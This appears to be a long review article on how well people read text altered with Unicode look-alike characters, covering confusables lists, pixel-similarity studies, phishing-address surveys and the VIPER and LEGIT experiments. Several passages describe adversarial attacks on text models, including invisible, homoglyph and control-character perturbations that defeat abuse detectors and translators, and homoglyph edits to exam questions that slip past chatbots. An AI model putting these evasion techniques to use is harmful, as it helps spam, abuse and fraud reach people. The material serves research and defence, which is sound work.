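# How well people read text written in unfamiliar Unicode look-alike letters, and how knowing the language helps

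## Look-alike characters and what it means for altered text to be readable

Altered text is writing in which someone has replaced some letters with other characters or added marks to them, usually so that software misreads it but people can still read it. The replacements come from Unicode, the standard that nearly all computers use to encode the world's writing systems. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, counted 143,859 characters in the March 2020 version, and many of these resemble Latin letters. Fraudsters use them to imitate the web addresses of well-known companies. Other people use them to get spam or abuse past filters, hide copied passages from plagiarism detectors, or decorate social media posts. Whether people can still read the result depends on the shapes of the new characters and on how much readers can guess from knowing the language.

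### Code points, glyphs and fonts

A computer stores each letter as a number, which Unicode calls a code point. Programmers write code points in hexadecimal after "U+", so the small Latin a is U+0061. A code point identifies an abstract character, and the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard* leaves the character's appearance to the font. The shape a font draws for a character is called a glyph. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a paper on the trouble that unusual characters cause in linguists' text collections, describes the display of a file as a chain from bits to code point to character to glyph. A person sees only the glyph, while most software that processes text works with the code points.

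Here is one word in four spellings.

| Spelling | As displayed | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Latin | bank | U+0062, U+0061, U+006E, U+006B |
| With a Cyrillic а | bаnk | U+0062, U+0430, U+006E, U+006B |
| With added accents | ḃáńḱ | U+1E03, U+00E1, U+0144, U+1E31 |
| In Fraktur letters | 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 | U+1D51F, U+1D51E, U+1D52B, U+1D528 |

In most fonts the first two spellings look exactly alike. The third is plainly the same word with small marks added, and the fourth is in Fraktur, which resembles the lettering of old newspaper mastheads. A program that searches for "bank" by comparing code points will find the first and miss the other three, and the spelling with the Cyrillic а is no closer to a match than the Fraktur one.

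The Fraktur spelling uses different characters from the ordinary word, although it looks like a change of font. If a designer sets "bank" in a Fraktur typeface, the code points stay the same and every program still finds the word. The Unicode Consortium generally does not give font variants their own code points, but it made an exception for styled letters that mathematicians use as separate symbols, which are the characters in the last row. Their style is part of the code point, so they look odd in any font, and software treats them as different letters. Di Cristofaro gave three text-analysis programs a short sentence that contained emojis and the word "love" in decorative letters. A person would count eight items in it, but one program counted nine and the other two counted thirteen.

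### Two reasons to call a character a look-alike

A homoglyph is a character used in place of another because the two look alike, or because a list gives them as look-alikes. The definition has two parts because researchers use the word in two ways. Deng and colleagues define a homoglyph by visual similarity alone. Di Cristofaro quotes a similar definition but also applies the term to double-struck capitals and other ornamental letters, which readers would not mistake for plain ones.

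The Cyrillic а counts as a substitute for the Latin a because the two share a glyph in common fonts, although they belong to different alphabets and Unicode records no relationship between them. The Fraktur 𝔨 counts because Unicode records it as a variant of k, although a reader who has never seen Fraktur may see little resemblance. A substitute like 𝔨, which stands for the same letter but has a clearly different shape, is called visually dissimilar.

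Unicode records which characters are variants of each other through what the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls compatibility equivalence. Compatibility-equivalent characters represent the same abstract character but may look or behave differently, such as a circled 1 and a plain 1, or the Fraktur ℌ and H (Unicode Consortium, *Unicode Normalization Forms*, 2020). A standard procedure called compatibility normalization, or NFKC, replaces such variants with their ordinary equivalents, so 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 becomes "bank". It doesn't change the Cyrillic а in bаnk, because that character is not a variant of the Latin one, and it doesn't remove the accents from ḃáńḱ.

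So software can most easily undo the spelling that gives readers the most trouble, but it leaves unchanged the spelling that readers cannot tell from the original. NFKC also turns a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, which matters a good deal in a formula, and the Consortium warns that programmers must not apply it blindly to arbitrary text.

For similarity of shape there is a separate list. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) comes with a file of look-alikes that sorts characters into groups and gives each group a representative. To compare two strings, a program splits accented letters into letter and accent, drops characters that have no visible form, and replaces each remaining character with the representative of its group. The outcome is the string's skeleton. Two strings X and Y count as look-alikes exactly when their skeletons match:

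skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

By this test bаnk matches "bank", but ḃáńḱ does not, because the test keeps its accents. Matching is also transitive, so if one character matches a second and the second matches a third, the first must match the third, however little they look alike. The Coptic letter sima matches the Latin c in this way, through a Greek form of sigma. People's judgements of resemblance are not transitive, and the Consortium accepts that its test will sometimes match strings that people can tell apart.

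The compilers of this list used programs that searched fonts for identical glyphs, and took suggestions from volunteers, some of them native readers of the scripts in question. They also drew on the compatibility records that NFKC uses, so the list reflects kinship as well as shape and includes the Fraktur letters of 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨. *ShamFinder* (2019), a study of deceptive web addresses, describes several listed characters as visually distinct from the original letter but close to it in meaning.

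Occasionally a character stands for one letter but looks like another. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, found 31 such cases. One is the long s of old printing, ſ, which NFKC converts to s but the list of look-alikes pairs with f. A program that applies NFKC turns "ſame" into "same", but a person who does not know the old letter may well read "fame".

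### Unnoticed, confusable, legible

Papers on text attacks often use a single word, such as "readable" or "imperceptible", for three different properties, and an altered text can have some of these without the others.

A change goes unnoticed when a reader sees the altered text without realising that anything is unusual. A letter is confusable with another when the two are so similar that a reader may mistake one for the other. This definition is about people, unlike the Consortium's test, which is a computation on a list. A word is legible when a reader can decipher it, however obvious the alteration. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) define legibility this way in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, based on whether a literate person can work out the altered words, and observe that most alterations of text are perceptible.

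The spelling with the Cyrillic а normally has all three properties. 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 has at most the last. Readers see that the letters are strange and don't confuse 𝔨 with k, but many can still make out the word. ḃáńḱ is harder to classify because it depends on the reader. An English reader might mistake the accent on á for a speck of dirt on the screen, but to a Hungarian reader, a and á are different vowels. The Consortium calls confusability within a script "extremely user-dependent" and gives accented letters as its example.

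A reader can also miss an alteration and misread the word, as when someone mistakes the ſ in "ſame" for an f and reads "fame". Even when two letters are easily confused, a reader may still notice the change, because fonts differ in the characters they cover. If a font has no Cyrillic letters, the computer may take the а from another font, making it slightly heavier than the letters around it.

*Influences of Human Demographics, Brand Familiarity and Security Backgrounds on Homograph Recognition* (2019), a survey of people in Japan with 2,067 responses, found that recognising imitations of well-known web addresses depends sharply on shape. When the visual similarity between the imitation and the real address was below 99.9%, 16.60% of participants recognised the imitation. At 99.9% the figure fell to 0.19%, and at 100% recognition was impossible. The drop is more informative than the starting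 level, because only 13.95% of participants correctly recognised the real addresses, so the task was evidently hard, or the scoring strict, even without deceptive letters. Knowledge of computer security affected the answers, but a job or degree in computing did not.

Whether altered text must go unnoticed or only be readable depends on the attacker's purpose. A false bank address fails as soon as the victim notices something odd. An insult in disguised letters does its harm as long as the target can read it, and the disguise may even be part of the joke. Seth and colleagues have the second situation in mind when they require an altered message to be legible rather than unnoticeable.

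### The readability constraint

The readability constraint requires that people still read altered text as the original message. Without it, attacking a text system would be trivial. For example, anyone can change a spam filter's output by replacing the spam with random letters, but people can't read the original message in the result.

Write x for the original text, x′ for the altered text and f for the system, so that f(x) is its output: a verdict of "spam", say, or a translation. Write m(r, c, x) for the meaning that a reader r assigns to the text x in a context c. Then x′ qualifies only if

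m(r, c, x′) = m(r, c, x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The first condition concerns people, and the second concerns the machine. The first does not require x′ to look like x. 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 meets it for any reader who reads the word as "bank", while "ſame" ("same" written with a long s) fails it for any reader who reads the word as "fame".

The first condition is met automatically when readers can't see that the text has been altered. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) count a change as imperceptible if a program that follows the Unicode rules displays the text exactly as before, or if the difference is too slight for an average reader with common fonts to notice. They found four kinds of change that fit this definition. The first adds characters that have no visible glyph. The second replaces letters with homoglyphs, which have the same or nearly the same glyph. The third uses control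 characters to display letters in a different order from the one in the file, and the fourth uses other control characters to remove neighbouring characters from the display while leaving them in the file.

In that study, the second condition is f(p(x)) ≠ f(x), where p alters the text and a budget limits how many changes it may make. Boucher and colleagues tested budgets of zero to five changes on eight systems, three of them commercial, in tasks that included translating text, detecting abusive comments and recognizing names. A single change often degraded a system's output significantly, and three changes broke most of the vulnerable systems. On one detector of abusive comments, three of the four methods cut performance by up to 75%. Characters without a glyph had no effect on that detector, possibly because it discarded them first.

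When altered text looks identical to the original, these results don't need to be tested on readers, because experts and beginners alike will read both versions the same way. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam text messages, checked whether the display is identical on the devices people use. It reports that messages with invisible characters or homoglyphs arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

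The argument is less secure for homoglyphs, because they are described only as visually similar to the original letters, not identical. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues tested a defence that turned each altered text into an image and had a character-recognition program read it back, so that the software had to work from the glyphs, as people do. This stopped every attack of the other three kinds and most of the homoglyph attacks, but the program misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters. At least some of the replacements must therefore have looked different from the originals in the font they used. Readers may not have stumbled over these, since people are much better than a recognition program at ignoring a slightly misshapen letter.

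The second condition has become harder to meet since 2021. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a paper on exam questions that students might give to a chatbot, notes that the most popular language models can often recognise a homoglyph and restore the original character. It looks for characters that a model fails to recognise but a student can still read easily. Some of the candidates for the digit 7 look quite different from a 7. Once the search moves beyond identical shapes, the text is no longer automatically readable to people, so the first condition has to be checked too.

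Both r and c matter here, and the definition fixes neither. The first, r, is the reader. Someone who grew up with old German books reads 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 at a glance, while someone who learned the Latin alphabet last year may not get past the first letter. No altered text satisfies the condition for every reader, so researchers have to choose a group of readers and decide what share of them must be able to read the text. Nine in ten might be enough for an exam question, while a far smaller share is enough for a spammer who sends a million messages.

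Seth and colleagues say that legibility depends on context, the positions of the altered letters and the reader's background knowledge, among other things. They also criticize many attacks for using only rules of thumb to keep text legible, such as assuming that one or two changed characters in a sentence do no harm. A reader who sees 𝔨 on its own may have no idea which letter it is. In 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 the other three letters narrow the choice, and in "she paid the cheque into the 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨" the reader can nearly guess the word before reaching it. A password or a booking reference has no such context, so the reader has to recognize every character by its shape.

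## People's ratings of Unicode's official list of look-alikes

In 2019 the *ShamFinder* team, researchers in Japan who were looking for fake web addresses, needed a list of characters that people might mistake for ordinary letters. Unicode's official list of confusables then held 6,296 pairs, but people maintain it by hand, and the team found that it left out many look-alikes. So the team made a second list by comparing pictures of characters, and asked people to rate pairs from both lists. The raters saw the characters outside of words, so they had only the shapes to go on.

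### Counting the pixels that differ

The researchers drew each character in a single font, GNU Unifont, as a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels. Write I₁(i, j) for the pixel in row i and column j of one image, with 1 for black and 0 for white, and I₂(i, j) for the same pixel in the other image. The difference Δ between the two characters is the number of pixels that do not match:

Δ = Σᵢ Σⱼ |I₁(i, j) − I₂(i, j)|

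Δ is 0 for identical images and 1,024 if every pixel differs. Here is an invented example on a 5-by-5 pixel grid, with # for black.

```
    c           e       c, moved right
. # # # .   . # # # .   . . # # #
# . . . .   # . . . #   . # . . .
# . . . .   # # # # #   . # . . .
# . . . .   # . . . .   . # . . .
. # # # .   . # # # .   . . # # #
```

The c and the e differ in one pixel in the second row and four in the third, so Δ = 0 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 5. The first c and the c shifted one step right differ in two pixels in every row, so Δ = 10. By this count the first c is closer to the e than to the shifted c, although any human reader would see the two c's as more alike.

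Other pixel measures have similar problems. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common one, gives identical images a score of 1. In *RaySpace*, the blogger paultendo used it to compare the Latin a with the Cyrillic а, whose outlines are identical in most sans-serif fonts. The pair scored only 0.41 because the computer drew the two letters with slightly different edges.

*ShamFinder* avoided most of this by using one font and a fixed grid. It compared every pair among 52,457 characters allowed in web addresses and kept those with a Δ of at most 4 pixels, under half a percent of the image. It dropped characters with fewer than ten black pixels, which were mostly punctuation and loose accents. The resulting list has 13,208 pairs, only 127 of which are also on Unicode's list.

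The two lists overlap so little because they tend to include different kinds of look-alikes. For the letter o, the pixel count mostly produced accented versions, since an accent adds only a few black pixels, while Unicode's list has mostly round characters.

### How many pixels people overlook

The team then checked whether its cut-off of 4 matched what people see. It recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them images of two characters side by side. It asked, "Are they distinct or confusing?", with answers from 1 ("very distinct") through 3 ("neutral") to 5 ("very confusing").

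For each value of Δ from 0 to 8, the team randomly picked 20 pairs of a lowercase Latin letter and a possible look-alike, 180 pairs in all. It added 30 pairs of unrelated letters to catch careless workers. It threw out all the answers of anyone who called an unrelated pair confusing or two identical images distinct. Ten workers remained, with 900 usable answers about the 180 pairs, an average of five per pair.

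Scores fell as Δ rose. Raters usually found the letters confusing at Δ = 4 (mean 3.57, median 4) and distinct at Δ = 5 (mean 2.57, median 2).

A single extra pixel probably doesn't lower ratings by a full point on a five-point scale. Each mean is based on 20 pairs and roughly 100 answers, so a different sample of letters might have put the drop a pixel or two higher or lower. Some pairs at Δ = 5 still got high scores, but the team kept the lower cut-off to be cautious. It also tested the cut-off only on Latin letters, although about 69% of the characters in its list are Korean syllables. A Korean reader may immediately notice a difference of a few pixels that an English reader would miss.

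### The official list against the pixel count

In the second experiment, 28 raters judged 30 pairs from Unicode's list, again with lowercase Latin letters. The team compared these ratings with those for 100 pairs from its own list and 30 random pairs.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 30 | 513 | mostly close to 1 |
| Unicode's list | 30 | 513 | median 4, mean below 4 |
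| Pixel count (Δ of 4 or less) | 100 | 486 | median 4, mean above 4 |

People therefore found a typical pair from Unicode's list confusing. *ShamFinder* also concludes that the pairs from the pixel count are more confusable than Unicode's, but the screening of raters biased that comparison. A fifth of the 100 pixel-count pairs had a Δ of 0, and the team had removed everyone who called such a pair distinct, so those pairs could not get a low score, whereas most of Unicode's could. The screening also held down the scores of the random pairs, because the team removed anyone who found one of them confusing.

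### Why some official look-alikes look "very distinct"

People rated three of Unicode's pairs, one for u and two for y, "very distinct" more often than any others. Some listed pairs, such as k and the Fraktur 𝔨, are related only in meaning. The Unicode Consortium gives two further reasons in the current version of its documentation (18.0.0, published on 27 August 2026).

One difference between the list and the 2019 ratings is the choice of font. The list's compilers mainly used the fonts in which operating systems display menus and addresses, while the raters saw GNU Unifont. The compilers removed a candidate pair only if the two characters were always distinct at common sizes, both within and across fonts, so a pair that looks alike in even one font stays on the list.

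Which pairs look alike depends heavily on the font, even among ordinary web browsers. In June 2026 the security company Whisper drew candidate pairs from Unicode's list in the fonts of three browser set-ups and compared the shapes by computer. It counted 2,402 pairs as confusable in at least one set-up, but only 400 in all three.

The other reason is that matching is transitive. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of i and the Turkish ı, which has no dot. The two look the same under an acute accent, which replaces the dot, so they belong to one group. Without the accent, anyone who compares them can see the difference.

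Larger groups contain more pairs of characters that nobody ever compared. Deng and colleagues found 1,313 groups among the characters on the 2020 list that their fonts could display. Nearly all had ten members or fewer, but the largest had 71, or 2,485 pairs (71 × 70 / 2). The compilers can build a group of that size from only 70 judgements of likeness, each linking one more character to the rest.

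The Unicode Consortium accepts these extra matches because a graded measure of closeness would take more computing and better data. They do little harm when a program uses the list for its intended purpose, flagging suspicious names, because someone can then check those names more carefully. They are a problem when a researcher takes a character from the list and assumes that people will not notice it. A stricter file, intentional.txt, contains characters that a designer would probably draw identically within one typeface.

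The main list has changed only modestly in size since the experiments. paultendo put it at about 6,565 mapped characters in 2026, and the Unicode Consortium has now released the final files for version 18.0.0 in *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026). The list still has large gaps. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden marks in text, describes it as sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indian scripts. A pair may be missing only because no one has proposed it yet.

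### Comparing letters and reading them

The raters in both experiments saw two letters side by side and judged how alike they looked. Reading altered text differs from this task, partly because the reader sees the substitute without the original next to it and so may overlook a difference that a rater would spot.

Readers also usually see the rest of the word. For example, the Unicode Consortium lists the Cyrillic string сігсӀе as a match for the Latin word "circle", with г in place of r. The two letters are fairly easy to tell apart side by side, but most English readers will probably read the г in сігсӀе as an r, because no other letter makes a word there.

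Nobody asked the raters to name the letters, either, so you can't tell from their scores whether people would read the letters correctly. Someone who knows Fraktur could read 𝔨 as k and still call the two very distinct. The ſ in "ſame" is an s, but raters would presumably score it as similar to f.

### Fake addresses in the Japanese survey

The survey of 2,067 internet users in Japan came closer to ordinary reading, because it showed whole web addresses without the originals for comparison. Participants saw 18 addresses connected with nine well-known brands, decided whether each was safe, and gave a reason. *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition* (Thao, Sawaya and colleagues, 2019) lists the answers for each address. These answers change how to interpret the fall in recognition from 16.60% to 0.19% as similarity reached 99.9%.

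The higher figure is an average over seven fakes, and the lower one comes from a single address, an imitation of booking.com with a slightly different g. Of the 2,067 participants, 4 correctly explained what was wrong with that address.

The similarity scores are SSIM values for the image of the whole address, so they can't be compared with Δ. One accent changes only a small part of a long address, so paypâl.com still scored 99.3%. Five of the seven fakes "below 99.9%" scored above 99%. The survey therefore shows a sharp fall between a visible accent and an almost invisible change, but provides little evidence about letters that look very different.

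Similarity poorly predicted what people noticed in the seven domain names. Goole.co.jp was the least similar, at 83.8%, yet only 8.08% of participants correctly explained what was wrong with it, the lowest share. The highest share, 22.79%, was for faeceb0ok.com, which had nearly the same similarity, 84.5%. People who know the brand may well read "goole" as "google", however much the images differ.

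Many more participants suspected a fake than could correctly explain why. Thao and colleagues counted a fake as recognised only if the participant gave a fitting reason. This excluded the 63.28% who called the false booking.com a fake for a wrong or unclear reason. A similar share, 63.43%, rejected a false paypal.com that looked exactly like the real one, so they can't have been reacting to the altered letter. Participants also distrusted genuine addresses, and 86.89% rejected amazonaws.com, which belongs to Amazon. For genuine addresses, the researchers accepted any correct answer, whatever the reason, so strict scoring doesn't explain this result.

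People who are less wary miss even ordinary letters substituted for one another. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), an experiment on email links, 91.3% of the control group fell for an address with "googie" in place of "google". This group could check the address only in the small text a browser shows when the pointer rests on a link. In two groups that saw the address in a larger, fixed-width font, 63.6% and 53.6% still fell for it.

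People can read the word a fraudster intended whether or not they notice the changed letter. They may take "googie" for "google" and miss the change. But someone who calls paypâl.com a fake because of its accent has evidently also read "paypal", since otherwise the accent would not look out of place.

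## Recovering whole sentences: the 2019 VIPER experiment

A whole sentence gives readers far more help than an isolated letter or a web address. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced up to 80% of the characters in English sentences and asked six people to type out the originals. Even in the hardest condition, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average. That figure reflects both what they could see and what they could guess, and it covers very different kinds of substitutes.

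### Three sets of substitutes

Eger and colleagues altered the sentences with a program called VIPER, short for "visual perturber", which replaces each character independently with probability p. At p = 0.2, about a third of five-letter words stay intact (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At p = 0.8, only about one in 3,000 does (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), and a five-letter word keeps an average of one original letter.

VIPER takes each replacement from a list of up to 20 substitutes for the original character. The team made these lists in three ways, which it called character embedding spaces (CES).

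The image-based method, ICES, chooses substitutes only by how characters look. The researchers drew each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and recorded the brightness of every pixel, which gives 576 numbers per character. A character's substitutes are those with the closest numbers, and they may well be different letters. For example, the Greek Λ is a close match for A, and an h can turn into a b. Like the pixel count in *ShamFinder*, this comparison can miss an obvious likeness. Eger and colleagues note that an ordinary s and a small raised ˢ are dissimilar by this measure.

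The description-based method, DCES, uses the written description that Unicode gives every character and ignores the character's shape. For example, Unicode describes a as LATIN SMALL LETTER A and à as LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE. A character can replace a letter if its description names the same letter in the same case.

ECES, where the first E stands for "easy", has exactly one substitute for each of the 52 capital and small letters. The researchers picked the substitutes by hand, and each is the original letter with a mark above or below it.

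| Method | Basis for choosing substitutes | Substitutes per letter | Example | Alters digits and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICES | Similar pixels | 20 | Λ for A | Yes |
| DCES | Same letter in the Unicode description | Up to 20 | à for a, и for i | No |
| ECES | One accent, chosen by hand | 1 | ĉ for c | No |

ICES and DCES produce quite different lists. On average, only four or five of a character's 20 substitutes appear in both.

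Many DCES substitutes are accented letters, but others look quite different from the letters they replace. One substitute for i is the Cyrillic и, which is described as CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER I because it stands for a similar vowel. As Eger and colleagues point out, it looks more like a mirror image of n. The substitutes for e include the Cyrillic э, which faces the other way. An English reader who knows no Russian can't tell from its shape that и stands for i. Given "wиll", such a reader might consider "wall", "well" and "will", and would need the rest of the sentence to choose.

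The same rule allows the Cyrillic а in bаnk, so DCES substitutions range from invisible changes to letters that many readers have never seen. DCES excludes the Fraktur letters in 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 because their code points lie far beyond the first 30,000.

### What the six readers had to do

The readers were university employees and students with native or near-native English. The sentences they read came from data for testing software that labels parts of speech and phrases. Eger and colleagues' printed examples include a plant shutdown and a stock price, so readers of business news would have found the material familiar.

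The experiment had eleven conditions: clean text, ICES and DCES at probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and ECES at 0.4 and 0.8. Each condition had 60 to 120 sentences, and no reader received more than 20 sentences from any one condition. A condition with 60 sentences could therefore involve as few as three of the six readers.

The team considered testing people on the same grammatical labelling as the software, but that would have required trained annotators. Instead, they asked people to type out the sentences, which anyone who reads English can do.

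To score an answer, the researchers used the edit distance, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Write x for the original sentence, y for what the reader typed, d(x, y) for the edit distance and |x| for the length of x. The error rate is then

error rate = d(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|).

Eger and colleagues averaged this over all sentences and readers. It is roughly the share of characters that people got wrong.

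A reader can misunderstand a message even when the error rate is low. If the original is "will now cut output" and the reader types "will not cut output", one of 19 characters is wrong, an error rate of about 5%. But the meaning is reversed, so the altered text would fail the readability constraint.

### What they recovered

The readers made mistakes even with clean text, typically misspellings or the wrong kind of quotation mark. On average they reproduced exactly 72.5% of the clean sentences and 75% of the sentences with ECES accents.

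Accents are unlikely to make a sentence easier to copy. With 60 to 120 clean sentences, a gap of 2.5 percentage points is only two or three sentences, and the error rate per character was actually slightly higher for accented text. Eger and colleagues suggest this was because more of the accented sentences happened to contain quotation marks. The accents evidently had almost no effect on these readers' accuracy.

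Having VIPER accent 80% of the letters instead of 40% also made almost no difference, so the researchers merged the two conditions. This may be partly because ECES always replaces a given letter in the same way. In "Mř. Ĉôffêê iŝ â přôfêssoř", every altered e is an ê, so a reader only has to work it out once. Under DCES, an e might become è in one word and э in the next.

With ICES and DCES, the error rate rose steadily as VIPER replaced more characters. It never exceeded 7%, even at a replacement probability of 0.8, which is where the 93% figure comes from.

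The 93% includes characters that VIPER left alone. If all the mistakes at p = 0.8 fell on altered characters, 7 errors per 100 characters would mean 7 errors per 80 altered ones, or nearly 9%. But some of the mistakes must have been copying errors of the kind that people made with clean text, so the readers probably failed to identify somewhat less than 9% of the altered characters.

When VIPER replaced 40% of the characters using DCES, three programs in the study that label parts of speech fell below 60% of their normal scores. ECES lowered the software's scores almost exactly as much as DCES, although people found ECES much easier to read. The likely reason is that these programs, which date from 2019 or earlier, had little or no information about the shapes of characters, so they handled ê no better than э, while readers could still see the e in ê.

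### Why the letters chosen by name were easier

The readers made fewer errors with DCES, which ignores shape, than with ICES, which chooses replacement characters by how similar their shapes are. This is surprising if legibility depends mainly on visual similarity, and Eger and colleagues offer two explanations.

One is that DCES always keeps some version of the same letter, while ICES may put a different letter in its place. A reader who sees a strange letter at least knows that something needs working out. But if the h in "hat" turns into a b, the reader sees "bat" and has no reason to doubt it unless it doesn't fit the sentence.

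The other explanation is that ICES also altered digits and punctuation, which DCES left alone. One of the printed ICES sentences is about a shutdown that "will cut output by about 4,320 cars". Someone who knows English can restore "output" from a few of its letters, but the sentence would make just as much sense with 4,820 cars. Eger and colleagues observe that numbers were especially hard to recover.

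It matters to anyone choosing substitutes which explanation accounts for more of the gap. If the first accounts for most of it, words written in ICES letters are harder to read, but if most of the extra errors were in numbers, the words may have been about equally readable under both methods. Separate error rates for letters and digits would settle this, but Eger and colleagues report only a combined rate.

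The way VIPER chooses substitutes may also have contributed. In a footnote, Eger and colleagues write that a substitute's chance of selection is proportional to its distance from the original character, which would mean that VIPER favoured the least similar of the 20 candidates. The wording may be a slip, but if it is accurate, this rule made ICES text harder to read and did not affect DCES, which treats all its substitutes as equally close.

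The advantage of DCES doesn't show that people can easily read visually dissimilar letters. Many of its substitutes were ordinary accented letters, and the error rate is an average over all the substitutes. Readers could have done very well with í and badly with и and still had a low average error rate.

### From characters to words

People read words, so the more useful figure is how many words the readers recovered. Suppose that they got each letter right with a probability of 0.93, independently of the others. The probability of getting a whole five-letter word right would then be

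0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70.

If readers identified each letter correctly 93% of the time, three in ten five-letter words would contain a mistake. They would read a sentence of twenty such words without a mistake less than once in a thousand attempts, since 0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007.

Real errors are not independent, because readers use the letters they recognise to work out the others. A reader who has made out s, t, o and c in "stock" hardly needs to see the k. A reader who recognises the word gets all five letters right, including any that would have been illegible alone. But a reader who settles on the wrong word is likely to get several letters wrong at once.

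In *BERT-Defense*, a later study from the same university, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) asked 27 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to restore altered sentences. One original sentence began "china gives us regulators access". After the researchers had heavily scrambled and mistyped it, a worker restored it as "hain gives us regulators escape to dubai suborder". "Escape" and "access" match only in their third letter, so this one wrong guess produced a cluster of wrong letters. Keller and colleagues note that when people failed, they tended to write a grammatical sentence that had little to do with the original. These alterations were much harsher than a change of letter shapes, but a reader who misjudges a word in look-alike letters would make the same kind of error.

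The number of words a reader gets right depends heavily on how much the wrong letters cluster in the same words. If a reader gets 35 of the 500 letters in 100 five-letter words wrong (7%), the number of correct words can range from 65, when each error falls in a different word, to 93, when the errors fill seven words.

| How the 35 errors fall | Words with an error | Words fully right |
|---|---|---|
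| All in the same few words | 7 | 93% |
| Independently | about 30 | about 70% |
| Each in a different word | 35 | 65% |

A rate of 93% per character could therefore mean that anywhere from 65% to 93% of words were correct. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 70%, near the low end. The readers probably did considerably better than that, because they were choosing among English words. In the ICES conditions, some of the errors also fell on digits and punctuation, leaving fewer in the words. But Eger and colleagues don't report how many words were correct, and they give the share of perfect sentences only for clean and accented text.

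### How robust are people?

In their abstract, Eger and colleagues describe people as "very robust" to visual changes in text. Their results support this for simple accents. For ICES and DCES, the claim holds for skilled readers of English who see a whole sentence and take as long as they like.

Six readers from a university are a narrow sample. People still learning English know fewer words, and weak readers may struggle with sentences that an academic restores easily. Keller and colleagues tested a more varied group of 20 native and 7 non-native speakers and found no significant difference between the two. With only seven non-native speakers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also tested many kinds of alteration together, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar letters in particular.

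Eger and colleagues did not measure reading time either, so a reader who recognised a word at once got the same score as one who puzzled over it for half a minute. The readers also knew that someone had altered the text, and their task was to restore it, whereas a person glancing at a message on a phone may delete it. A spammer therefore needs text that people can read quickly, not just text they can eventually decipher.

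Keller and colleagues' workers took 43.9 minutes on average for about 60 sentences, or roughly 44 seconds per sentence. This includes typing, and it combines clean text with sentences altered in different ways, so the extra time that unfamiliar letters added could be anywhere from a small part of the 44 seconds to most of it.

The experiment's most serious gap is that it had no condition without context. Every altered letter stood in an English sentence, so nobody can tell how many of the 93% the readers recognised by shape and how many they inferred. The researchers could have separated the two by showing the same substitutes in random strings of letters, or in pseudowords, as later experiments on accents did. The digits in the ICES conditions come closest to such a test, because knowing English rarely helps a reader work out a missing digit. People found digits harder than letters, which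 suggests that context helped them a good deal with the letters. This evidence is weak, since digits differ from letters in other ways and only ICES altered digits.

The experiment was harder than many real situations in one respect. VIPER alters all parts of a sentence alike, so at p = 0.8 the readers had to work out each word using neighbouring words that were just as damaged. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter may disguise only that word. Eger and colleagues mention this selective approach but didn't use it, because the words that matter differ from one task to another. Readers would probably do better with a single disguised word in an otherwise clean sentence.

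Later work has applied the result to conditions the experiment didn't test. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) cites it as showing that people are robust to visual changes, and includes such changes in a collection of alterations that people should be able to read. But Eger and Benz chose their substitutes by a new method, using a neural network to compare pictures of some 65,000 characters. The method is more like ICES, the harder of the two large sets, than DCES, and it draws on over twice as many characters. They tested the new substitutes on software but not on readers. Seth and colleagues, who had people judge altered words shown without a sentence, point out that VIPER does not guarantee legibility. Keller and colleagues, whose team included Eger, were more careful in 2021 and described people as only "seemingly very robust" to VIPER's replacements.

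## Judging single altered words without a sentence: the LEGIT dataset

Eger and colleagues always put their altered letters in sentences, where the neighbouring words could help readers work out a doubtful word. In 2023, Seth and colleagues instead showed people altered versions of single English words, asked which ones they could read, and published the answers as a dataset called LEGIT, short for "legibility tests". Readers still had some help from the language because they knew that every string stood for a word, but they couldn't use grammar or subject matter.

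### How the researchers altered the words

The words came from a list of the 10,000 most frequent words in a very large collection of English text. Seth and colleagues kept 7,600 of them, each 4 to 14 letters long. They also removed swear words and slurs to protect the raters, so LEGIT lacks some of the words that users have most reason to disguise.

For each alteration the researchers set a fraction n of the letters to replace and a rank k for the substitutes. In a word w with |w| letters, their program replaced

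⌊n·|w|⌋

letters, where the brackets mean rounding down. With n = 0.6, for example, it replaced three of the six letters in "planet" (0.6 × 6 = 3.6), picking them at random. Each chosen letter gave way to its k-th nearest look-alike. At k = 1 that is the closest match, while at k = 25 the program passes over 24 closer ones. The candidates were 12,287 characters from over 100 scripts. The Fraktur letters of 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 lie outside this range, as they did in VIPER.

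Which characters count as "nearest" depends on how a computer compares shapes. The researchers drew every character in GNU Unifont, the font that *ShamFinder* used, and tried five ways of turning the images into numbers. One used the pixels directly, and the other four used neural networks trained on images. The researchers then judged 400 pairs of altered words themselves. They preferred the pixel method's words in 73% of its comparisons, the highest rate, and the worst network's words in only 23%. For LEGIT they kept the pixel method and two of the networks, CLIP and TrOCR, the second of which was originally built to read text in images.

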